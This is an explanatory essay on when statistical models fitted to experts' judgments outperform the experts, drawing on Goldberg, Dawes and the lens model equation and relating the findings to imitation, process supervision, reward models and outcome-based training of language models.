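# When imitating expert judgment beats or falls short of training on outcomes

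## What does it mean to train on expert judgment, on steps or on outcomes?

Many professionals judge cases from limited information. A doctor estimates how ill a patient is, and an admissions officer guesses which applicants will do well. Since the 1960s psychologists have built simple statistical models of such experts. They fit a formula to an expert's judgments on a set of cases, then apply it to new cases. The formula is fitted only to the expert's judgments, not to the facts the expert was trying to predict. Yet it often predicts those facts better than the expert does. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reported this result for clinical psychologists.

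Developers of AI systems face a related choice between training a system to copy what experts do, rewarding it for each sound step in its work, and rewarding it for good results. The psychologists' formulas show that a model trained to copy experts can outperform them, at least on one kind of task. This contradicts the common view that copying has a hard limit. Verma (2026), for example, writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, that a model copying someone may catch up with that person but will never overtake them. How widely the psychologists' result applies matters in practice, because experts' opinions are usually much easier to collect than outcomes.

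### Judges, cues and accuracy

The terms psychologists use for judgment apply to AI with little change. A *judge* is a person, usually an expert, who predicts or grades something from the information available. Each piece of that information is a *cue*, and what the judgment is meant to predict is the *criterion*. For a weather forecaster, today's temperature is a cue and tomorrow's weather is the criterion. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study from 1955 in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was the patients' results on a standard IQ test.

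Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy by the correlation between the judgments and the criterion, which they call the judge's *validity*. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 when they show no such tendency, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The median psychologist in the 1955 study had a validity of 0.47, well above the 0 expected from guessing but far from perfect.

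In a classroom exercise from the University of Pennsylvania, a judge predicts five students' final scores from two earlier grades. A formula is then fitted to the judge's predictions, without using the true scores.

| Earlier grades | True score | Judge's prediction | Formula fitted to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 71 | 69 | 71.3 |
| A, C | 77 | 79 | 77.1 |
| B−, B− | 79 | 80 | 79.2 |
| C, B+ | 83 | 85 | 83.3 |
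| A, B+ | 89 | 87 | 89.1 |

To calculate the correlation, we subtract the average true score from each true score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. We do the same for the predictions, multiply the two results for each student, add the five products and divide by four (one less than the number of students). The correlation with the true scores is 0.956 for the judge's predictions and almost exactly 1 for the formula's.

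If D+ counts as 1 and A as 5, the true scores follow the rule 55 + 2 × first grade + 6 × second grade. Each of the judge's predictions is one or two points too high or too low. The best-fitting formula for those predictions is 55.3 + 1.96 × first grade + 6 × second grade, which is nearly the true rule. The errors had no pattern that a weighted sum of the two grades could reproduce, so they barely affected the formula. This example is contrived, because real criteria seldom follow an exact rule and real judges make errors that do have a pattern.

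### Noise and bias

Suppose a foundation asks four reviewers to score a research proposal from 0 to 100. They give it 62, 66, 74 and 78, an average of 70, but the project's later results show that it deserved 60. The ten-point difference is *bias*, systematic error that averaging many judgments doesn't remove. The scatter of the four scores around 70 is *noise*, error that varies at random between judges, or between occasions for a single judge.

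Bias and noise add up to the total error when the errors are squared. The four reviewers are off by 2, 6, 14 and 18 points, and the average of the squares is 140. Bias accounts for 100 of that (10 squared) and noise for the other 40. If the foundation uses the average score of 70 instead of any one reviewer's, it removes the noise but is still left with the 100 from bias.

Averaging reviewers' judgments rarely removes all the noise. When reviewers err independently, the typical noise in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so four reviewers halve it and twelve cut it to a bit under a third. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), said that having 12 insurance underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. That slightly overstates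 the reduction in noise, but he is right about the bias, because adding more underwriters doesn't reduce an error they all share.

Noise is also harder to notice than bias. You can't tell from a single score of 78 whether the reviewer is usually generous or was in a good mood that day. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman says that people can recognize bias in a single decision but can see noise only in a collection of them.

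The same error can be noise or bias, depending on whose judgments one pools. If a reviewer always scores eight points below her colleagues, her harshness is a bias in her own scores but adds noise to the panel's. A formula fitted to her scores alone will be harsh too, but fitting it to the whole panel's scores removes most of the harshness.

Validity also doesn't reflect some kinds of bias. If every reviewer scores every proposal ten points too high, the correlation with the criterion doesn't change, because the differences between scores stay the same. Validity does fall when reviewers weigh the cues wrongly, for instance by giving too much credit for a famous university. A formula fitted to their scores will copy that weight and apply it to every future proposal.

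A model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge because it is consistent. Goldberg wrote that the clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue and distraction lead him to judge identical cases differently. This random error can only lower his accuracy. A formula always gives the same answer to the same cues, but it loses whatever good sense the judge has that a weighted sum cannot express. Psychologists call replacing the judge with such a formula "bootstrapping".

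### One grader, three kinds of training

Suppose the foundation builds an AI system to grade its proposals. In one proposal, the applicants request money to test whether a cheap blood marker predicts kidney failure, using 40 patients. The cues include the proposal's text, its budget and the applicants' record. The foundation could train the system on three things.

Its archive holds thousands of old proposals with the reviews and scores that experts gave them. Under *imitation*, the system learns to reproduce those reviews and scores. Given the kidney proposal, it learns to produce the reviewer's text and score of 74. Whether the marker turned out to work does not affect the training.

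Under *process supervision*, the system writes its review step by step, and training rewards each sound step. One step might calculate whether 40 patients are enough to detect the effect that the applicants expect. A correct calculation earns credit even if the project later succeeds by luck. A program can check the arithmetic, but the foundation would have to ask a statistician to check a step such as "the control group is badly chosen". So process supervision often still relies on expert judgment, but in smaller pieces that are easier to check.

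Under *outcome-based training*, the foundation looks up what became of the projects it funded and rewards the system for high scores on those that succeeded and low scores on those that failed. The reward doesn't depend on how the system reached its score, so a system that spotted a fatal flaw in the design gets the same reward as one that merely picked up on the applicants' formatting, if both give the same score. The foundation has no outcomes for the projects it turned down.

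The foundation must also decide what counts as success, which is hard. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, that people judge open-ended research output by subjective qualities such as insightfulness. If the foundation convenes a panel after five years to say which projects were worthwhile, its "outcomes" are again expert judgments, made with better information. Outcomes are clearly distinct from opinions when a test can settle the matter, as with the blood marker, but the distinction is less clear in many other cases.

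### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In *supervised learning*, developers give the model an input with the desired output and adjust the weights slightly to make that output more probable. When the desired outputs are texts written by experts, developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and each update raises the probability of the tokens the expert wrote.

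In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes several attempts at a task, something scores each one, and the update makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This requires no target output, but if all the attempts score the same, the model can't learn from them. Verma had this problem with a search agent whose queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way. A short round of imitation on a few hundred good examples allowed the agent to start learning.

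With language models, supervised learning often means imitation and reinforcement learning often means training on outcomes, but neither has to. If the foundation's grader only had to output a number, supervised learning on the recorded successes and failures would be enough. Psychologists use supervised learning this way when they fit statistical formulas to real diagnoses. Reinforcement learning is most useful when the result is known but the work leading up to it is not, as with the foundation's past proposals, since nobody has written down the ideal review of each one. Sang and colleagues make the same argument about research reports, for which they consider complete demonstrations prohibitively expensive and often infeasible to collect.

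### Reward models

Reinforcement learning requires scores, but experts are too slow to read millions of attempts. Developers therefore often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict the score a judge would give.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard method. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the training assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

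P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. In the foundation's case, experts would compare pairs of reviews of the same proposal.

The reward model is a model of the judge in much the same sense as Goldberg's, but it uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum and choices instead of ratings. It is again fitted only to opinions. Lambert describes the judges' choices as noisy reflections of an underlying strength that the method tries to recover. As before, the model should be able to average away some of the judges' noise, but it should also learn their biases. If the experts favored long reviews, for example, it will score long reviews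 highly.

In the bootstrapping studies, Goldberg used his formulas only to score existing cases, whereas developers train another network to write whatever the reward model scores highest. That network does not have to imitate the experts, so it may write reviews that they prefer to any of their own. It may also produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is why Lambert calls the reward model a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that matters.

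So reward models blur the three categories, because the method is reinforcement learning but the signal usually comes indirectly from expert judgment. Other reward models use different signals. Lambert distinguishes *outcome reward models*, trained on whether the final answer was correct, from *process reward models*, trained on whether each step was correct. He also mentions a hybrid that labels a step by having a model continue from it many times and recording how the attempts end. What a system learned from therefore depends on where the reward model's labels came from.

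### What present language models train on

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, is imitation, in which the model learns to predict the next token of text written by experts and non-experts. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens to pretrain the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to Lambert's figures, its earlier reasoning model R1 took 2.8 million hours of processor time for pretraining and 147,000 for reinforcement learning, though the share of processor time spent on reinforcement learning has grown quickly since.

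Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It is also imitation, but the examples come from a different source. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe many others copied, learned from roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other language models.

After that, the training signals differ. For tone, helpfulness and other matters of taste, developers use reward models, sometimes with little direct input from human judges. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, gets all the rewards in its human-feedback stage from a ready-made reward model. This stage uses prompts from a public collection of human preferences but does not train on the preferences themselves.

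For mathematics and programming, developers can train a model using a *verifier*, an automatic check that a result is right, such as a test suite. This is the purest form of outcome-based training, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls it the dominant approach for reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers did not need a learned reward model, whose noise might have outweighed the training signal, because a program could check every task in the training set.

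Tasks such as grading proposals fall in between, and the 2026 recipes rely on rubrics for them. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, and a language model judges an answer against each. *PaperGym* uses rubrics to train models that write research plans, a task closely related to the foundation's grading. *DeepSeek-V4* uses verifiers for tasks that are easy to check, and for the rest it replaces the usual reward model with a language model that reasons about the answer under a rubric. Scoring with a rubric is still a form of judgment, even though it looks more objective than a panel's overall impression. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that the approach depends heavily on the quality of the judging model.

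Lambert divides current practice into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He treats process supervision as a type of reward model, not a separate stage. Sang and colleagues credit R1 with showing that rewards for outcomes alone could produce step-by-step reasoning, which made costly labels for each step less necessary.

Some developers now use imitation again at the end of training. DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models with reinforcement learning, then combined their skills in one final model through distillation, in which the final model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. Lambert finds the same last stage in Kimi K3, with nine specialists, and in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten. The experts imitated in this stage are other models that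 were trained partly on outcomes.

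## How often does a statistical model of an expert beat the expert?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians should combine what they know about a patient in their heads or with a formula. He reviewed 20 studies and concluded that formulas predicted better. For a fair comparison, he required that the clinician and the formula use the same information, and that the formula's measured accuracy not be inflated by chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993) that researchers had run close to 140 such comparisons, and only a few had favored the clinician.

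Meehl's formulas typically had an advantage over the experts because they were fitted to what actually happened to earlier patients. The formulas in the bootstrapping studies lack this advantage because they are fitted to the expert's judgments. Writers on the subject often treat the two comparisons as the same. For example, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) traces the success of bootstrapping to Meehl's book, although Meehl was studying the first comparison.

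### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg ran the second contest on a task that seemed to suit clinicians. The judges saw a patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire, and had to judge whether the patient was psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern across the scales. If so, a formula that only adds up weighted scores should do badly. Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and a little under half of the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

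Goldberg fitted a formula with one weight per scale to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the psychologists and the formulas against the patients' diagnoses. The mean validity was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. The formula did better than the psychologist it came from in 25 of 29 cases (86%).

The formulas often beat the psychologists, but only by a little. Suppose we pick one psychotic and one neurotic patient at random and compare their scores. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the psychotic patient has the higher score about 66% of the time at a validity of 0.28, and about 68% of the time at 0.31. No formula's validity was more than 0.07 above its psychologist's, and none was more than about 0.01 below.

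Accuracy varied much more among the psychologists than between the psychologists and their formulas. The psychologists' validities ran from 0.14 to 0.39. The best formula reached 0.43, higher than any psychologist, and it came from someone whose own ratings reached 0.36. The worst formula scored 0.16. So it matters a great deal whom one copies, but people mostly need such formulas when they have no outcome data, and then they can't easily tell who the good judges are. Goldberg looked for a way to identify them, but how closely a psychologist's ratings followed a weighted sum of the scales was unrelated to how accurate the ratings were.

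So far, Goldberg had tested each formula on the same patients whose ratings he used to build it. To see how the formulas would do in practice, he built them on some of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest.

| Profiles used to build each formula | Comparisons the formula won | Mean gain in validity |
|---|---|---|
| All 861 (tested on the same patients) | 86% | 0.03 |
| Half | 86% | 0.03 |
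| A seventh (123) | 79% | 0.02 |
| A tenth (86) | 72% | 0.02 |

The formula's advantage shrinks when its 11 weights are fitted to fewer ratings, because they then reflect more of the psychologist's random error. It shrinks faster in a smaller data set. In the setting where the psychologists were most accurate, all 29 formulas beat them when Goldberg built the formulas on all 200 patients, with a mean gain of 0.05. When he built them on 33 patients and tested them on the rest, they won 62% of the comparisons and gained 0.01.

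The diagnoses were also judgments, made by hospital staff with fuller information. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", a word that testers normally use when the people who set the criterion had not seen the test scores. In the other four, staff may have relied on the same 11 scales, which could make a weighted sum of those scales look more accurate than it is. In the three uncontaminated samples, the typical formula was ahead by 0.02 and by 0.10 and behind by 0.07. It was behind in the largest sample, so across the 300 patients in all three, the formulas were on average about 0.02 behind. Three samples are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the overall gain of 0.03.

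Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise, but this was still well above the typical psychologist's 0.28. Reward models resemble the formula fitted to the average more than one fitted to a single psychologist, because developers usually fit them to the choices of many people.

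### Students, ellipses and admissions

Other researchers soon found that models of experts also beat the experts, but by very different margins. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collected the results of five early comparisons.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Mean validity of judges | Mean validity of their formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 |
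| First-year grades at Illinois | Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The same grades | 41 Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Later ratings by faculty | An admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| The "worth" of ellipses | 6 trained volunteers | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Wiggins and Kohen (1971) found the largest gain. They asked psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois to act as judges and predict the first-year grades of other students from ten facts about each, including test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reports 98 judges and 110 students, while Dawes reports 80 and 90. Every judge was less accurate than the formula modeled on his or her own predictions. Most of the formulas also beat the best single judge and the combined forecast of all the judges, whereas Goldberg's typical formula had not beaten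 the combined forecast of his judges.

The Illinois judges were students with no particular training in forecasting grades. When 41 graduate students in Oregon made the same predictions, their formulas gained 0.06, about a third of the gain at Illinois. Wiggins and Kohen also tested their formulas on the same cases they had fitted them to. This is less serious than it would be for a formula fitted to real grades, because the fitting never used the grades, but they didn't test how well the formulas would have done with the next year's students.

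Yntema and Torgerson (1961) had the opposite kind of task, artificial but with a known right answer. They showed people 180 ellipses that differed in size, shape and color, and each ellipse had a "worth" that the experimenters had calculated. The rule multiplied the features in pairs and added the three products, so it was not a weighted sum. Over 11 days the volunteers judged all the ellipses once a day and learned the correct worth after each one, almost 2,000 lessons in all. On the twelfth day they judged without feedback. Their validity was 0.84, and formulas fitted to their answers reached 0.89. (Goldberg attributes these figures to a single volunteer, but Armstrong gives them as averages over six.)

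A weighted sum could beat people who had practiced the real rule for 11 days because worth always rose with each feature, which makes a sum a close approximation of the rule. According to Dawes, adding the three features with equal weights gives a correlation of 0.97 with the true worth. Ignoring the multiplication therefore reduced the formulas' accuracy only a little, while inconsistency reduced the volunteers' accuracy more. Yntema and Torgerson also asked the volunteers how much weight they gave to size, shape and color. A formula using those stated weights also reached a correlation of 0.89.

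The admissions study is the weakest of the five. Dawes compared an Oregon committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings faculty later gave the same people as graduate students. The committee's correlation of 0.19 rests on only 23 students, and in a group that small, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.2. Armstrong writes that the formula modeled on the committee correlated with later success about twice as well as the committee did, but Dawes's table gives that formula a correlation of 0.25. The correlation that is twice 0.19 belongs to a different formula, which Dawes fitted to the later faculty ratings, so Armstrong may have confused the two formulas.

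Armstrong found eleven published comparisons of experts' forecasts with those of their models. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and about equal in two. He calls the gains "generally substantial", but he bases some of his ratings on how often the model was more accurate rather than by how much. For instance, he rates the gain as large in a study of five stock analysts because their models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. In five of the eleven studies, the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same cases. Dawes knew of one published exception, a study of bank loan officers in which whether the model or the expert was more accurate depended on how one scaled the financial ratios.

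Camerer (1981) made a more modest theoretical claim in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*. He combined the mathematics of such models with evidence about how people judge, and concluded that the models improve judgments "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions.

### The average gain

Two later reviews pooled the evidence. The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered 259 task environments from 78 papers that appeared between 1954 and 2006. An environment is one prediction task under one set of conditions, and each had 19 judges on average. The mean validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers, according to its abstract, so the final averages may differ a little.

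A validity of 0.55 is far higher than Goldberg's psychologists achieved, and the mix of tasks explains much of the difference. About four in five of the 259 environments were laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues, and in most of these the judges could learn the task over repeated trials. Only 27 of the environments involved experts.

Kaufmann and Wittmann were stricter about realism. They left out every study in which judges got feedback or a chance to learn, reasoning that people rarely get such feedback at work. That excluded the ellipses. They kept 35 studies, with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of judges, in medicine, business, education, psychology and a few other fields. The mean gain was 0.07.

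| Mean gain in validity from using the model | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and Wittmann |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Novices | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Experts | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The two reviews agree closely, but they share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. Both suggest that most of the models' well-known advantage is over students. The average gain over experts, the people one would want to copy, is close to zero.

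The expert figure is also uncertain. Kaufmann and Wittmann's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10 for experts, so models of experts could do slightly worse than the experts themselves. The interval for novices runs from 0.03 to 0.20. Because the two intervals overlap, the gap between experts and novices is not firmly established. Two of the novice results also look suspicious. In a 1978 study, eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale, and the models supposedly beat them by 0.73 and 0.67, several times the largest gain among the experts. Without those two tasks, the mean for novices drops from 0.12 to about 0.10.

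How often the model wins depends on how one counts. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that models were ahead in 42 of the 52 tasks, but in their task-by-task figures models were ahead in 35, behind in 11, and level to two decimals in 6. The median gain is 0.04. In the 28 tasks where all the judges were experts, models were ahead in 19 and behind in 8. That is a win rate of 68%, compared with Goldberg's 86%, though he counted individual psychologists on one task and Kaufmann and Wittmann's results are averages over groups of judges.

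If a foundation replaced its proposal reviewers with a formula, the formula would probably be about as accurate as a typical reviewer and cost far less to run. The foundation would be unwise to expect a noticeable improvement in quality.

### Does measurement error hide a larger gain?

Kaufmann and Wittmann argue that the usual averages understate the benefit. Judgments and criteria both contain measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero. After correcting for this in 44 of the tasks, they estimate the gain at 0.23 instead of 0.07.

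Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann set out the method in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013). It divides the agreement between the formula fitted to the judge and the formula fitted to the criterion by the square root of the product of the judge's and the criterion's reliabilities. A reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the agreement grows by a quarter.

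Correcting for error in the criterion makes sense if we want to know how well a formula predicts the truth rather than a flawed record of it. Correcting for the judge's unreliability is harder to defend, because a formula fitted to many judgments has already removed most of that error, and the correction may count the same benefit twice. A hospital that adopts the formula also won't see the corrected gain in its own records, which still contain the errors.

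The correction also reverses the order of experts and novices, with a corrected gain of 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. Even the uncorrected gains that Kaufmann and Wittmann list beside these are 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, almost the opposite of their main result, though they averaged these differently and over slightly fewer tasks. They conclude that they found no clear evidence that expertise matters. It would be fairer to say that the data are too limited to show how much it matters.

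### What the judges saw, and what counted as the truth

Few of the pooled numbers come from tests on new cases. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated each model's validity from summary statistics in the original papers, and they say that only new cases can settle how valid a model is. Goldberg's results suggest that testing on new cases makes little difference when each judge has rated a hundred cases or more. But a quarter of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments had about 25 judgments per judge or fewer. With so few, the advantage Goldberg found for models over judges nearly disappeared.

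Another problem is that the "outcome" was sometimes itself an opinion. In one medical study, 13 physicians judged how severe patients' heart failure was, and the criterion was the judgment of a single other physician. Models of the 13 did better than they did by 0.08, but this shows only that the models' predictions were closer to that physician's judgments. Such cases don't seem to explain the average gain, however. Kaufmann and Wittmann found a mean gain of 0.08 in the 33 tasks with an objective criterion, such as stock prices or marathon times, and 0.03 in the four where the criterion was someone's judgment.

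The evidence is also old. Half of Karelaia and Hogarth's papers appeared before 1984, and the newest study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's set dates from 2004. Most of the judges in that set worked from written profiles, so they saw only the cues the researchers had chosen. This follows Meehl's rule that both sides should have the same information, but it excludes whatever an expert would notice in person. Only one of the medical studies used real material. In that study, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and judged the severity of each case. The models of their judgments scored 0.01 lower than the pathologists did in predicting how long the patients lived.

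## Why does the model win, and when does the expert win instead?

Replacing an expert with a weighted-sum model removes the noise in the expert's judgments but also discards any knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. The model wins when the noise hurt accuracy more than the discarded knowledge helped it. An equation from 1964 quantifies both effects.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the judge and the world. A doctor can't observe a patient's future, only symptoms and test results, and both the doctor's judgment and the patient's future have some relation to them. To measure those relations, researchers fit two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the judge's ratings and the other predicts the criterion. Hammond, Hursch and Todd showed how the judge's validity, r, depends on the two formulas, and Tucker rewrote their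 result in the form that Goldberg used:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Symbol | What it measures | Goldberg's typical psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Re | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion | 0.46 |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| G | The correlation between those two weighted sums | 0.68 |
| C | The correlation between what the two weighted sums leave over | 0.08 |

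The equation comes from splitting the ratings and the criterion into two parts each, after scaling both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is the formula's prediction plus a leftover. The predictions have a standard deviation of Rs and the leftovers have one of √(1 − Rs²), because the squares must add up to 1. The criterion splits in the same way, into parts with standard deviations of Re and √(1 − Re²). The standard fitting method guarantees that the leftovers don't correlate with any weighted sum of the cues. So the predicted part of the ratings can correlate only with the predicted part of the criterion, and the leftovers only with the leftovers. Each term of the equation is one of these two correlations multiplied by the standard deviations of the parts involved.

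Now replace the judge with the formula. A formula has no leftovers, so Rs becomes 1, the last term disappears, and the validity is G·Re. Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

For Goldberg's psychologists, the model's consistency raises accuracy by 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07. Losing the part of their judgment that the model doesn't capture lowers accuracy by 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. Before rounding, the difference is just under 0.03, which is the gain Goldberg measured.

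The equation also shows where the psychologists lost accuracy.

| | Validity |
|---|---|
| The best weighted sum of the 11 scales | 0.46 |
| The typical psychologist's weights, applied perfectly | 0.31 |
| The same weights, applied as the psychologist applied them | 0.24 |
| The same, plus whatever the psychologist knew beyond the weights | 0.29 |

(The last figure differs slightly from the measured 0.28 because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people.) Wrong weights lowered the psychologists' accuracy by 0.15, about twice as much as inconsistency did, and a model of the judge corrects only the inconsistency.

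With these numbers, C would have to be about 0.13 for the typical psychologist to match the formula, and in some samples it was at least that high. In the sample of 181 patients where the formulas fell 0.07 behind, C was 0.19, and dropping the leftovers reduced accuracy by 0.10. Applying the psychologists' weights consistently added only 0.03, because those weights bore little relation to the right ones (G was 0.24). In the smallest sample, of 42 patients, C was −0.16, so the psychologists did worse when they departed from their own weights, and the formulas came out 0.10 ahead. Chance probably explains part of these differences between samples.

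Psychologists often call Rs the judge's consistency, which is a little misleading. Someone who consistently applied a complicated rule would also have a low Rs, because a weighted sum would predict their ratings badly. In Goldberg's data, a weighted sum accounts for 59% of the variation in the typical psychologist's ratings (0.77 squared). Measuring how much of the rest is noise requires giving the same judge the same case twice. Goldberg cites a decade of research in which, for many kinds of clinical decision, formulas predicted a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeated ratings did. If that holds here, most of the remaining 41% is noise.

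The equation also suggests why models gain so little over experts. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. With each group's averages in the formula for the advantage, models of experts gain 0.09 from consistency and lose 0.06 by leaving out what the weighted sum doesn't capture. Models of novices gain 0.14 and lose only 0.01. So experts do seem to know things that a weighted sum misses. The data may exaggerate this difference between experts and novices, though, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero when papers didn't report it. Many laboratory papers didn't, and most of the novices took part in laboratory experiments.

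### Do the expert's weights matter?

The usual explanation of bootstrapping is that the expert has good weights and the formula applies them without error. Dawes accepted this explanation in 1971, arguing that if a decision maker follows valid principles poorly, a model will extract the principles. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong." He had never checked whether the weights had to come from an expert.

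To check, Dawes had an assistant build formulas with random weights. The assistant first set the direction of each cue so that a higher value pointed to a higher criterion. He then drew each weight from a bell curve, ignoring any minus sign, and made 10,000 such formulas for each data set. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight. This requires putting the cues on a common scale first, since otherwise a test score of 700 would far outweigh a grade average of 3.5. Dawes reported the results for five data sets in his 1979 paper.

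| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
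| "Worth" of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The last column comes from tests on new cases. The average random formula did at least as well as the judges in all five data sets. It beat the models of the judges in three, once by only 0.01, and did worse than them in two. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five.

Dawes's explanation is that weights matter much less than people expect. Suppose one admissions officer counts test scores twice as heavily as grades, and a colleague does the reverse. If scores and grades are unrelated, their totals still correlate at 0.80. If scores and grades correlate at 0.5, as two measures of ability might, the totals correlate at 0.93. Decision theorists call this a "flat maximum" because accuracy falls only slowly as the weights move away from the best ones. Dawes also worked out the case of a single cue whose true correlation with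 the criterion is 0.71. Misjudging that correlation by 0.3 in either direction raises the average squared error only from 0.50 to about 0.59.

Equal weights predict better than random formulas do on average because averaging thousands of random formulas gives a formula with equal weights. As with a panel that beats its typical member, the average of several predictions that are each somewhat right correlates with the truth better than the individual predictions do on average.

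More surprisingly, equal weights also beat weights fitted to real outcomes in three of the five data sets. This happened where data were scarce. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better on new cases, and the grade studies had 90 students for ten cues. Weights do matter once there are enough outcomes to estimate them. In Goldberg's data, which had 861 patients for 11 cues, fitted weights reached 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

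Random formulas may beat people mainly because they are as consistent as any other formula, so their success doesn't show that noise is harmless. It does undermine the idea that a model of the judge works by distilling the judge's expertise, because the experts' weights in these data added little beyond knowing which direction each cue points. Dawes wrote in 1972 that he wasn't quite ready to give up the older idea. The ellipse experiment gives some reason for caution, since its volunteers had 11 days of practice with correct answers and the formulas fitted to them beat random weights by 0.05.

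### Choosing the cues and combining them

If experts' weights add so little, their skill may lie in choosing the variables. Dawes concluded that good prediction is mostly a matter of choosing the right variables and then adding them up. In his view, people are good at choosing variables but bad at adding them up. He thought they also know how to code a cue, which means turning an observation into a number with a clear direction. He gives the example of chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to consider.

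Goldberg's data support the point about choosing variables. A formula from his earlier work uses only five of the 11 scales, adding three and subtracting two with equal weight. Its validity was 0.44, close to the best possible 0.46 and well above the 0.34 for equal weights on all 11 scales. Most of the improvement came from knowing which scales to leave out. The psychologists seem to have lacked that knowledge, since the formula beat every one of them.

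The best-known evidence for this division of labor is Einhorn's 1972 study of pathologists who judged biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease. The pathologists coded the features they saw, then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with survival times. According to Dawes, the correlations between the two were all close to zero, and some had the wrong sign. But a formula fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the features the same doctors had coded. Dawes gives no figure for how well it predicted, and doesn't say whether Einhorn tested it on new patients.

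Models of the pathologists' overall ratings did not help here, and in Kaufmann and Wittmann's data they did slightly worse than the doctors. The equation explains this, since the gain from consistency is a multiple of G. If a doctor's weights are unrelated to the right ones, applying them more consistently achieves nothing. The useful knowledge was in the coded features, and learning how to combine them required outcome data.

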